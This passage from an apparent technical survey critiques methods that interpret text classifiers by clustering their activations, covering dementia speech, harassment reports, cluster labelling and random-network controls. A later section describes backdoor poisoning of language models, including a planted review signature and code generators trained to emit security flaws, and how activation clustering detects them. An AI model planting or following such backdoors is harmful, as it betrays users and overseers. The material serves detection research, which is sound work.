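| Determiner | 0.14 | 0.129 | 1.1 |
| Adjective | 0.05 | 0.031 | 1.6 |
| Adverb | 0.04 | 0.041 | 1.0 |

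The ratios are rough because the two studies used different tagging programs. Still, only adjectives stand out, and adverbs occur at about their normal rate. Adjectives don't look like a general sign of dementia, since they make up 2.9% of patients' words and 3.3% of controls' words in the same word counts.

In one cluster from the story-recall task, interjections are as common as nouns, at 15% of words each. In picture descriptions, interjections are only about 5% of words. No one in the control group retold a story, so the difference could come from either the task or the disease.

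Common tags are also a poor basis for comparing groups of people, because the ten most common would probably be much the same in any two large samples of English speech. Karlekar and colleagues found the same ten for men and women with dementia and took this as a sign that the two groups' syntax does not differ significantly.

The paper also doesn't say whether the clusters came from the network that received the tags. If they did, the summary is partly circular, because sentences with similar tags would have similar inputs, and even an untrained network would tend to group them. Finding the same patterns in the words-only network would be much better evidence that it had learned something about grammar.

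### The same speakers in training and testing

Karlekar and colleagues used 80% of the data for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. They describe splitting the data by utterance and don't say that they kept each speaker's utterances in the same set. Each person contributed about 46 utterances on average, so a random split would put about 37 of them in the training set. Nearly every test utterance would come from someone whose correctly labeled speech the network had already seen, so the network could do well by learning individual speakers' habits.

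In *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020) warned that earlier studies of the collection had this problem. Studies had treated repeat interviews with one person as separate cases, so a model could learn to recognize a speaker in one interview and use that to label the next. To avoid repeated speakers, they created a new dataset of 156 people, balanced for age and gender. Their baseline classifier used a small set of language measures and reached 75% accuracy on 48 new people, half of them patients. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2018 accuracies because it counts people instead of utterances.

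In a study of depression, *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a speech model twice on the same amount of data and tested it on the same recordings, changing only whether some of the training recordings came from the people in the test. Accuracy was 97.7% with shared speakers and 58.7% with new ones. The effect of shared speakers is probably smaller on DementiaBank text, because a transcript doesn't reveal a person's voice. But patients described the same picture in different years, and they may have used similar words each time.

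Clusters can also mislead readers when many of the sentences come from the same speaker. The published examples of clarification requests could all come from one person, in which case they would show a personal habit rather than a pattern in dementia speech. Counting the speakers in each cluster would settle this, and ideally the pattern would also appear in a separate collection. Such checks are still too rare in the wider field. Huang, Su and colleagues (2026) reviewed 83 studies in *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* and listed insufficient external validation among the main limitations.

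### Patterns in harassment reports

SafeCity is an online forum where people describe sexual harassment they have experienced or witnessed. Karlekar and Bansal used 9,892 of its stories, each with a location and tags for the forms of harassment. They trained networks to recognise the three most common forms. A CNN-LSTM reached 86.5% accuracy for groping, 84.1% for ogling and 81.6% for commenting.

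They then clustered the activations and looked for common themes. One cluster of ogling reports and another of commenting reports described groups of men or boys standing around. A cluster of groping reports was about crowded buses. One cluster contained warnings about roads and a railway station at night, and another contained reports of abuse by a father, stepfather or brother.

Karlekar and Bansal infer from the first two clusters that some forms of harassment are more likely with large groups of men. The clusters alone can't establish this, because groups might be just as common in the other reports, and finding out requires counting them.

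In *Uncover Sexual Harassment Patterns from Personal Stories by Joint Key Element Extraction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) did so for the same stories. Two people labelled each story for the number and type of harassers, the place and the time of day, and a third settled disagreements. Commenting was more common with groups of harassers, and touching with a single harasser. Touching happened most often on public transport. More of the reported harassment happened at night than during the day.

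The clusters therefore pointed to real associations, but they were less useful for showing which patterns were most important. Apart from strangers, the most common harassers in the hand-labelled data were conductors and drivers, followed by friends and relatives. The published clusters include relatives but not conductors or drivers. This suggests using clusters to choose which patterns to count, and then counting them.

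### Proposals to map places and flag offenders

Karlekar and Bansal propose using clusters to map unsafe areas automatically. This is difficult with their own example, a cluster of places at night that mentions the Gurgaon–Sohna road, Kurla station and a highway at Mathura. The network seems to have grouped these reports because they describe places that are frightening or badly lit at night, so the cluster identifies a type of place rather than a location. At least two of the three quoted passages are general warnings that don't describe an incident.

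Mapping the reports doesn't require clusters, since each story already comes with a location. Interpreting the number of reports is harder, because it also depends on how many people pass through a place and how many of them use SafeCity. Suppose a station has 40 reports and 100,000 passengers, while a lane has 4 reports and 500 passersby. A map of reports would highlight the station, although the lane has 20 times as many reports per person. A place may also have no reports because nobody there uses SafeCity.

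The second proposal is an unofficial register of repeat offenders. Karlekar and Bansal presume that clusters would form around the names of people who appear in many reports, so that the accused would face several people's accounts instead of one. They couldn't test this because the dataset contains no identifying information.

Their evidence is the cluster about relatives, but it points the other way. The father, stepfather and brother in it are different people in different families, and the network grouped the reports because the offenders had similar roles. It learned to recognise forms of harassment, and a person's name seldom helps with that. Its vocabulary was also limited to 10,000 words. Networks of this kind usually replace every word outside the vocabulary with the same "unknown" symbol, so two uncommon names could look identical to it. (One version also read individual letters,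 which would reduce this problem.)

Even if every report in a cluster contained the same name, the cluster would not corroborate an accusation. Different people can share a name. Several reports can come from one person, from two witnesses to one incident, or from people who had read an earlier post. Reports support each other only if they are about the same person and their authors made them independently, and similar activations show neither. A text search would find reports that mention a name more reliably, because k-means can scatter them over several clusters. Someone would still have to investigate each report before warning others about the person.

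### What clustering the raw text would show

Neither 2018 study reports the number of clusters or how many had no recognisable pattern. Finding recognisable patterns in three out of five clusters would be impressive, but finding them in three out of 500 could easily be luck. The studies also don't compare their clusters with clusters of the original text, so we can't tell what the networks contributed.

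A simple version of this comparison would represent each sentence by its word counts and run k-means with the same number of clusters. Many of the published examples might well be grouped together again, because "Did I say facts?" and "Did I say elephant?" share three of their four words, and several harassment reports begin with almost the same phrase about a group of boys. If the clusters matched, they would still describe real patterns in the sentences, but they would not be evidence that the network had learned to detect those patterns during training.

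Clusters that appear only in the activations would be more informative. A network trained to recognise commenting might group reports of whistling with reports of insults, even if they shared few words. It might also separate two nearly identical sentences because a small difference changes the label. Researchers have compared activation clusters with raw-input clusters in work on poisoned training data, where someone has planted examples with false labels.

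A second useful control is the same network before training. Its filters have random weights, but similar sentences still produce somewhat similar activations. Clusters that appear only after training are much stronger evidence of something the network has learned.

### Related work on other text classifiers

Few later studies seem to have repeated the exact method of running k-means on a text classifier's activations and reading the clusters. Others developed parts of it.

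*Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019) studied single neurons. It ran all the training sentences through networks trained to translate or to classify topics, opinions and types of entity. For each neuron, it averaged the activation over all positions in a sentence and collected the sentences with the highest averages. These often shared a word, a phrase or a morpheme (a part of a word that carries meaning, such as "un-"). Averaging favours patterns that recur within a sentence, whereas with the maximum, used in the politeness network, one good match is enough.

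Jacovi and colleagues used clustering to separate the kinds of phrases that a single neuron, or filter, responds to. A filter's score for a three-word phrase is the sum of one contribution from each word, so each phrase can be represented by three numbers. They grouped the phrases that scored above the filter's threshold using mean shift, an algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. In one filter trained on Yelp reviews, the phrases in one cluster had a low, a medium and then a high contribution, while those in another had two high contributions followed by a low one.

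Balagopalan and Novikova instead studied the dementia data by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties of an utterance from BERT's activations. The best probe for sentence length was 93% accurate, but the best one for the depth of the grammatical structure reached only 36%, and probes for which words were present also did badly. They therefore gave the model 119 extra features for grammar and informative words such as "cookie". The model's accuracy rose from 71% to 76%.

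The gain is only about 20 of the 409 test utterances, and the paper doesn't report whether the test speakers were new. But the approach can reveal useful information that a network represents poorly, which clustering can't easily do. However, the researcher has to choose each property in advance, so a probe would not have discovered an unexpected pattern like the repeated question marks in the politeness data.

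## Naming a cluster and guarding against false patterns

A clustering algorithm returns numbered groups of sentences, so a researcher has to read each group and say what its sentences share. But people often see patterns even in sentences chosen at random. A cluster's name is therefore a guess, and the researcher should check it on sentences they didn't use to choose it.

### Which sentences to read

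Researchers often begin with the sentences nearest the centroid because these are the most typical of the cluster. But these sentences can make the cluster look more uniform than it is. In a cluster of 200 sentences, the ten nearest the centroid might all express thanks even if many of the other 190 don't. A random sample gives a better estimate of how common the pattern is. If 18 of 20 randomly sampled sentences express thanks, the share in the whole cluster is probably about 90%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

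The sentences nearest the centroid are also misleading when a cluster merges two patterns. If about half the sentences are thanks and about half are apologies, the centroid lies between the two groups, and the nearest sentences may be the few that contain both. A random sample from the cluster would show both patterns.

In *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models* (2024), human reviewers and ChatGPT each named clusters of Twitter profiles using a cluster's top ten words and a random sample of 20 profiles. For activation clusters, reading the sentences just outside the boundary also helps test the name. If a cluster is named "thanks" and those sentences express thanks too, the name doesn't explain why the algorithm left them out.

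### Three annotators and 279 clusters

Dalvi and colleagues found 1,000 clusters of words in context in BERT's last layer. Their labelling procedure would also work for clusters of sentences. They picked 279 clusters at random and had three people annotate them. For each cluster, the annotators saw a word cloud, with words sized by frequency, and sentences containing those words.

The annotators answered two questions with "yes", "no" or "don't know". One was "Is the cluster meaningful?" The other, about the cluster and its neighbour in the tree, was "Can the two clusters be combined to form a meaningful group?" After answering "yes", the annotator chose a label from a shared list or added a new one. Labels ran from general to specific, as in "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and a cluster could have several. A final step resolved disagreements.

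Annotators found 87% of the clusters meaningful and produced 174 labels. Of these, 152 were about meaning and only one, for words at the start of a sentence, was about syntax. These counts don't show that BERT groups words mainly by meaning, because annotators had instructions to look for meaning first, and Dalvi and colleagues had removed mostly grammatical words such as "the" and "of" before clustering.

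They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Two people who each randomly call 87% of clusters meaningful will agree about 77.5% of the time. The observed rate was 91.7%, which gives a kappa of about 0.63. The reported kappa is 0.61 for this question and 0.64 for the question about combining clusters.

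These values probably overstate the agreement, because they compare each annotator with the final answer, which came from the annotators themselves. If the final answer always followed the majority, the annotators would have disagreed on about a quarter of the clusters. Any two would have agreed about 83% of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.2 to 0.3. The 87% also has no baseline, because Dalvi and colleagues don't report how many random groups of words the annotators would have called meaningful.

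Agreement between annotators also depends on the clusters and on what the annotators see. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), annotators saw only word clouds and guessed what a model had predicted about a film review. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for word clouds from ordinary clustering and 0.86 for those from the paper's method.

A program can label some clusters by matching them with known categories. Dalvi and colleagues counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same tag. Parts of speech matched 30% of the 1,000 clusters, and patterns of capital letters matched 23%. No other set of categories matched more than 10%. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) built such tags into its annotation tool to save work. But known categories can't name a new pattern, and a suggested label may discourage an annotator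 from looking for one.

### Labels from language models

Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, asked ChatGPT to label the same BERT clusters. Human judges found 90.7% of its labels acceptable, with a kappa of 0.71, and considered 75.1% of the acceptable labels accurate, or about 68% of all labels. Judges rated ChatGPT's label at least as good as the human one for 75.5% of clusters and preferred the human label for 21.6%.

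ChatGPT often missed grammatical patterns, and *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in GPT-4o. The researchers used GPT-4o to label clusters of tokens from models trained on computer code. With a detailed prompt, 95.8% of its labels were acceptable. Its labels were better than the human ones in 83.2% of cases for meaning, but in only 38.4% for syntax. A single expert made these judgements, so they are less reliable than those of Mousi and colleagues.

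This weakness matters for sentence-level patterns, which are often about form. A language model given a cluster of blunt questions about deleted articles might well name it "article deletion". One remedy is to ask about form separately. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) describes a procedure that uses one prompt to get a name of two to six words from a language model and another to classify the pattern as semantic, syntactic, mixed or unclear.

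The model that labels the clusters also needs the words in context. Sharma and colleagues left the surrounding code out of an early prompt, and GPT-4o labelled the symbol "<" as an opening bracket when it was part of a type constraint. Sentences from the data also helped ChatGPT correct some of its labels for the BERT clusters.

A language model may also name a cluster that has no pattern. ChatGPT named 21 of 26 clusters that people had found uninterpretable. It may have noticed patterns that the people missed, or it may have written plausible names for unrelated words. Mixing in random groups and counting how many the model names would help distinguish these explanations. *Beyond Linear Concepts* treats labels as "hypotheses for inspection" and keeps them out of the measures used to find and assess clusters.

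### A BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

A name can accurately describe the sentences that most activate a neuron and still be wrong about what the neuron detects. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a clear example in neuron 221 of BERT's last layer. When they ran questions from Quora through the model, the ones that activated this neuron most were about the meaning of songs, such as "King of the Hill" by Johnny Cash. A reader who saw only these questions would conclude that the neuron detects song titles.

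In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron described events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In novels, they described a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list had a clear pattern, but the three patterns had nothing obvious in common.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets: 164,246 from Quora, 58,645 from a set of Wikipedia passages used for question answering, 203,736 from Wikipedia in general and 198,085 from novels. They represented each sentence by the 768 activations of BERT's CLS token in the last layer.

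They then made sets of ten sentences in three ways. For 25 sets, they took the sentences that activated a randomly chosen neuron most. For 33, they used a random direction, which is a list of 768 random numbers $v$. A sentence with activation vector $x$ gets the score

$$x \cdot v = \sum_{d=1}^{768} x_d v_d$$

and the set contains the ten highest-scoring sentences. For the other 29 sets, they picked sentences at random. Two annotators read each set and looked for a property that at least three sentences shared. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the set was random.

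| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| A random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random choice | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Annotators found far fewer patterns in random sets of sentences than in the top sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns in the top sentences. When they did find a pattern in a random set, it covered about 5 of the 10 sentences, compared with nearly 7 in the top sentences for neurons and random directions.

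But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Training gives a random direction no particular function, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the neuron has a function. The patterns also changed with the dataset. After grouping patterns with the same meaning, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 per neuron across the four datasets. A neuron's pattern is therefore also in doubt when its top sentences come from a single dataset, as they did in the politeness study.

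The exact percentages are uncertain because they are based on only five to eight neuron sets from each dataset. They also come from one layer of one model, though Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the same thing happens there.

### Why almost any direction can look meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that sentences from the four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell most of them apart. (Aharoni and Goldberg's clusters had also separated texts by source.) The sentences furthest along a direction in one dataset can therefore be far from those furthest along it in another.

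Combining the datasets wouldn't solve this problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations across each pair of datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one dataset had a higher activation than every top sentence from the other, so a combined top-ten list would show only one dataset's pattern.

The datasets explain why the patterns change, but not why they exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to local coherence, the tendency of sentences with similar activations to resemble each other. For example, suppose a network has two neurons and a dataset contains three groups of sentences with similar activations. The table gives invented activations for each group and its scores along two arbitrary directions.

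| Group | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score for (0.6, 0.8) | Score for (-0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | 8 | 2 | 6.4 | -5.2 |
| Recipes | -6 | 6 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Football | -3 | -8 | -8.2 | -2.4 |

Whichever group lies furthest along a direction fills the top of that direction's list. This is why the two arbitrary directions produce lists as clear as those for neuron 1, which seems to detect songs, and neuron 2, which seems to detect recipes. If the groups furthest along these neurons' directions in another dataset were about weather and travel, the same neurons would seem to detect those subjects.

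Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing how similar a direction's top sentences were to each other with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours among all the sentences. Their score runs from 0 for no overlap between the two sets of similarities to 1 for complete overlap. It averaged 0.026 for directions with a readable pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0004), but both scores are close to 0. This supports local coherence as one cause of the patterns, but only weakly supports their conclusion that it is the main one.

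A few unusual sentences also appear in the top-ten lists of many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, so a researcher reading the lists one by one could easily think that dozens of neurons detect song lyrics. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. Removing even the most distant 10% of sentences did not eliminate the misleading patterns.

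The last cause is annotator error. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets. The table above also shows that one annotator is not enough. Both annotators found a pattern in only 14% of random sets, but one working alone would have found a pattern in about a third of them on average. Even at the lower rate, two annotators reading 200 groups with no real pattern would agree that about 28 had one.

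### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Some neurons do have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT may represent a concept, such as mathematics.

A global concept has a direction that works from any starting point. If mathematics were a global concept, moving along its direction would always lead to more sentences about mathematics. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept has no direction. If mathematics were a local concept, sentences about it would be close together, but moving towards them from elsewhere wouldn't steadily increase the amount of mathematics.

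Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for concepts with a direction, using individual words as a rough substitute for concepts. They took 915 tokens that were common in all four datasets. For each neuron, they divided the sentences into five equal groups from lowest to highest activation and checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. Five frequencies in random order would steadily rise or fall with probability $2/5!$, or 1.7%.

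Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs passed this test. Only about 1.6% changed in the same direction in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, so global directions exist, but roughly 94% of the trends found in one dataset did not hold in all the others. The tokens with the most consistent trends were mostly punctuation and common words such as "can", "is" and "would".

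Distance-based grouping works better for local concepts, because it finds sentences that are close together and doesn't need a direction. In the example above, k-means with three clusters would find songs, recipes and football. Football is not at the top of either neuron's list, so someone who read only those lists would miss it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested neurons and directions, not clusters, but their results also call for care with clusters. If nearby sentences usually resemble each other, almost any small region of activation space will contain an interpretable group of sentences. Finding a good name for a cluster therefore shows that its sentences are similar, but not that the cluster has a natural boundary.

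Distance-based grouping therefore needs its own version of the random-direction control. The researcher can pick random sentences as centres and assign every other sentence to the nearest one, without then moving the centres as k-means does. If the resulting groups are as easy to name as the real clusters, the names are weak evidence of where the real boundaries lie.

### Random controls for newer methods

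Researchers have since applied random-direction controls to sparse autoencoders, which describe activations using learned directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had random parts. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72.

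The similarity is striking, but these controls are less random than those in the BERT study. Some versions kept their directions fixed but still learned when to use each one. Another let a direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above, so it could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the start. The results still show that a high interpretability score is poor evidence that a method has found the model's own features.

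Another control is an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 directions per autoencoder, then used the explanation to judge which marked tokens had really activated that direction.

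In the larger models, the explanations worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

A network with random weights still produces similar activity for similar inputs, so "responds to the word 'thanks'" can accurately describe a direction in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that directions in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. For sentence clusters, the equivalent check is whether the members share a pattern without sharing words.

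*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scan study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's example, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some principal components of the averaged activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. According to the paper, correcting for the number of tests would remove these results. But a classifier trained on the random activations also did better than chance, probably because words such as "awful" still affected them. The baseline for a trained model should therefore be the accuracy obtained from the random network, not 50%.

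Untrained networks don't always produce convincing patterns. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) grouped tokens by the signs (positive or negative) of their activations. They accepted a group only if its members shared more signs than expected for a random group of the same size. In 200 attempts on each of three untrained models, the method found no features in two models and one incoherent feature in the third.

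The strict test may explain part of the difference from Heap and colleagues' result. The input probably matters too, because Nalagatla and colleagues ran each token through the model once, on its own, which left a random network no repeated words to group. Researchers who cluster sentences can't avoid repeated words, so they should expect an untrained network to produce some readable clusters.

It helps to use two versions of this control. The first randomises every weight, and the second keeps the trained word embeddings and randomises the rest, as Heap and colleagues also did. A cluster that joins "thanks a lot" with "I'm very grateful" should be hard to find in the first version, because the two phrases share no words. If it appears in the second, the word embeddings already contain the similarity. If it appears only in the fully trained network, the later layers probably contribute to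 it.

### A procedure for checking a name

The following procedure combines these controls. It uses one dataset to suggest names and another to test them.

1. Cluster the first dataset. Make control groups of the same sizes from random sentences, from random directions or random centres, and from the same network with random weights.
2. Mix the real and control groups together. Have at least two people, or a person and a language model, name each group independently without knowing where it came from.
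3. Write each name as a rule that someone else could apply, such as "asks a question with no greeting, thanks or softening words".
4. Run the second dataset through the network and assign its sentences to the existing groups. Don't cluster again, because the new clusters might not correspond to the old ones.
5. Give the rules to new readers, who use them to predict which sentences belong to each group and which are decoys.
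6. Compare the readers' accuracy for the real clusters with their accuracy for the controls.

A random set of sentences shows how often readers name groups that have no pattern. It is used only in the naming stage because it has no rule for assigning new members. For k-means clusters and random centres, each new sentence goes to the nearest centre. This may not work well for other algorithms. Dalvi and colleagues found that it assigned words to their hierarchical clusters inaccurately because the clusters had irregular shapes. They got better results by training a classifier on the cluster labels, and 75% of its assignments on held-out data were correct.

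The passing score for a cluster's name should rise with the number of clusters tested. Suppose a reader judges 20 sentences per cluster, each equally likely to be a member or a decoy. Someone who guesses will get at least 14 right about 6% of the time, so if 14 is the passing score, about 3 of 50 useless names would pass. Raising the passing score to 16 lowers the expected number to 0.3.

If a name fits a similar cluster from the untrained network as well as it fits the real one, the pattern is probably in the wording of the sentences. A name that fits only the first dataset may still describe something real about it, so the second dataset has to contain the same kind of sentence. Stack Exchange requests are a fair test for a pattern found in Wikipedia requests, but novels may contain too few requests for the cluster to appear.

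## Testing the method on sentences planted in training data

A cluster's name can describe its sentences well enough for readers to predict which new ones belong, even if the network doesn't apply a separate rule to them. Nobody knows in advance which rules a politeness classifier has learned, so researchers can test the method by planting one. They add training examples that share an unusual feature and a false label, and confirm that the network has learned to connect the two. They then check whether clustering the activations separates the planted examples from the rest. Because they know which examples they planted, they can count the errors.

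The idea comes from computer security. An attacker can give a network a backdoor by adding examples, called poisoned examples, to its training set. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes the output whenever a particular feature, the trigger, appears. The network behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed using clustering to find the poisoned examples.

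### Film reviews with a planted signature

Chen and colleagues tested the method on images and on a film-review classifier built to Kim's design, which made it very similar to the politeness network. They copied some of the positive reviews, added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of each, labelled the copies negative and put them in the training set. The trained network classified positive reviews as negative whenever they ended with the signature.

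A signed positive review and a real negative review now get the same label, but for different reasons. The real one contains words like "dull", while the signed one contains praise and a signature. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to appear in the activations, and looked for it in five steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including the poisoned reviews.
2. Run the training reviews through it again and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
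3. Separate the reviews by label and work on each label alone.
4. Use ICA to reduce each activation vector to 10 independent components.
5. Split the vectors into two clusters with k-means.

For the negative label, this gave one cluster of 4,798 reviews and another of 479. The smaller cluster contained all the poisoned reviews and no others.

Chen and colleagues used LDA to list each cluster's main topic words, after removing words common in the whole dataset. The large cluster's words included "bad" and "dull", while the small cluster's included "good", "fun" and "travelerthehors", the signature with its ending cut off. A reader of these lists would notice that the small cluster doesn't belong among negative reviews.

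In this test, 6 or 14 components worked about as well as 10, but ICA worked better than PCA, and k-means was faster and more accurate than the other clustering algorithms tested. Someone looking for an unknown pattern couldn't compare settings this way, because the comparison requires knowing which sentences were planted.

It is also unclear which feature produced the split. The 479 reviews differ from the rest of the negative class both in having the signature and in being positive. A review classifier is trained to separate praise from criticism, so positive reviews falsely labelled negative might have formed their own cluster even without a signature. Chen and colleagues explain the method's success similarly, suggesting that poisoned examples still resemble their original class, which the network has to distinguish from the class they were moved to. In their digit experiments, the poisoned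 images' activations were close to those of genuine images from the original class. Adding mislabelled reviews without the signature would have shown how much the signature contributed.

### Three checks on whether a split means anything

Because k-means splits clean classes too, Chen and colleagues tried three ways to tell a meaningful split from an arbitrary one.

The most direct check for poisoning is to remove one cluster, train a new network on the remaining data and use it to classify the removed examples. The new network should mostly agree with the examples' labels if they were correct, and mostly assign the original class if they were false. The score is $l/p$, where $l$ is the number of removed examples that get their own label back and $p$ is the number that get the most common other label. A score below 1 suggests that the cluster is poisoned.

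Comparing cluster sizes takes less compute because it doesn't require retraining. Poisoned examples are usually a minority, so they should form a small cluster, while a clean class should split more evenly. The last check is the silhouette score, which should be higher when there really are two groups. The table gives the results for the negative reviews with and without the planted examples.

| Check | Poisoned | Clean |
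|---|---|---|
| Removed reviews that the new network calls negative | 5% | 100% (rounded) |
| Sizes of the two clusters | 9% and 91% | 56% and 44% |
| Silhouette score | 0.30 | 0.07 |

All three checks give the right answer here. The retraining scores were 0.01 for the poisoned reviews (the rounded percentages imply about 0.05, still far below 1) and 315.5 for the clean ones. The second score means the new network agreed with the label on about 99.7% of the removed clean reviews. That is surprisingly high for film reviews it had not seen in training, and the paper doesn't explain it.

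Only the retraining check worked on all ten classes that Chen and colleagues examined, most of which were image classes. The size check worked less well when a large share of the class was poisoned. A class of warning signs with 30% poisoned images split 29/71, almost the same as a clean class of handwritten fours, which split 30/70.

Silhouette scores also overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. The warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison, which contradicts the paper's statement that a class always scored higher when poisoned. Yet k-means had separated the poisoned warning signs with 100% accuracy. So a silhouette score alone doesn't show whether a split is meaningful.

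Retraining without a cluster is also useful outside security, because it tests whether the rest of the data teaches the network to treat the cluster's sentences the same way. Suppose a politeness classifier labels a cluster of blunt questions impolite. If it still does so after being retrained without them, the cluster isn't the only source of that rule. If it now labels them polite, the network needed those examples to learn the rule.

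### Clustering the raw input for comparison

Chen and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They poisoned 10% of each digit class by inverting a few pixels in the corner of each poisoned image and labeling it as the next digit. For comparison, they also applied the same procedure, with 10 independent components and two clusters, to the raw pixels. The dementia and harassment studies made no such comparison with raw input.

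Clustering the activations identified clean and poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the pixels reached 58.6%, which is lower than the roughly 90% that calling every image clean would have scored. Because so few images were poisoned, the F1 score is more informative than accuracy. This score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned images that are flagged), was 99.96% for the activations and 15.8% for the pixels. The two groups in the activations therefore differed from the two most obvious groups in the pixels, and the network had made the difference between clean and poisoned images much easier to find.

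But clustering the input pixels reached 90.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 86.4% when a third of each class was poisoned. Chen and colleagues also didn't include an untrained network as a control.

They didn't repeat the comparison on the reviews, where clustering word counts would probably have failed. Suppose two reviews have 20 different words each and share none. The squared distance between their word counts is 40, and adding the signature to one of them raises it only to 41, so the signature would hardly affect the k-means clusters. But listing the words that occur often under one label and never under the other would expose the signature. The review experiment shows that clustering can recover a planted rule, though this one was easy to find by other means.

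### Code generators without a trigger

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested the method on poison that is harder to detect. The models write Python code from English descriptions. In the poisoned examples, the description is ordinary and the code does what it should but has a security flaw. These examples have no signature to find, and there is no set of labels to divide them by.

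Improta trained three models on about 1,200 examples and raised the poisoned share from 0% to 20% in steps of five points. For each model, she clustered the activations in four ways, combining k-means or agglomerative clustering with PCA or t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data as a map by keeping near neighbours together. Even with 20% poison, the best F1 scores were 0.34 for a model called CodeT5+ and 0.40 for one called AST-T5. These are very poor results. Flagging every example as poisoned would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, which gives

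$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.33$$

The results also depended heavily on the settings. On entirely clean data, the method correctly classified 99% of the examples for CodeT5+ with PCA and agglomerative clustering, but only 39% with t-SNE and k-means. Using the second combination to clean the training set would discard about 730 of 1,200 good examples. No combination was best for all three models, and there is no obvious way to choose one without knowing which examples are poisoned.

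A program that scans code for known security flaws did better without using any model, scoring an F1 of 0.70 at 20% poison. So the flaws were partly visible in the data, even though clustering missed them.

These failures are good evidence against using clustering to clean such data, but weaker evidence about what clustering can reveal inside a model. Chen and colleagues checked that their networks had learned the planted rule. Improta measured how closely the generated code matched reference code, but didn't report how often the models produced the planted flaws. If the models had not learned to write flawed code for particular requests, their activations might not have formed a separate group.

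Clustering can group clean examples with poisoned ones even when the trigger is clear. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared their own detection method, which doesn't cluster activations, with CUBE, an earlier one that does. They poisoned 10% of the question-answering data for the language model Llama-2-7B, using rare words, an added sentence or a biblical style of writing as triggers. CUBE caught 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples, but its F1 scores were only 31% to 71%. In one dataset with 500 poisoned examples, an F1 score of about 40% means that CUBE also flagged roughly 1,500 clean ones. When nothing was poisoned, it kept an average of 73% of the data.

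The poisoned examples mostly stayed together, so the activations contained the pattern. But a reader who sampled 20 of the flagged examples in that dataset would find only about five with the trigger, and might well name the group after some other pattern.

### Speech models that group recordings by gender

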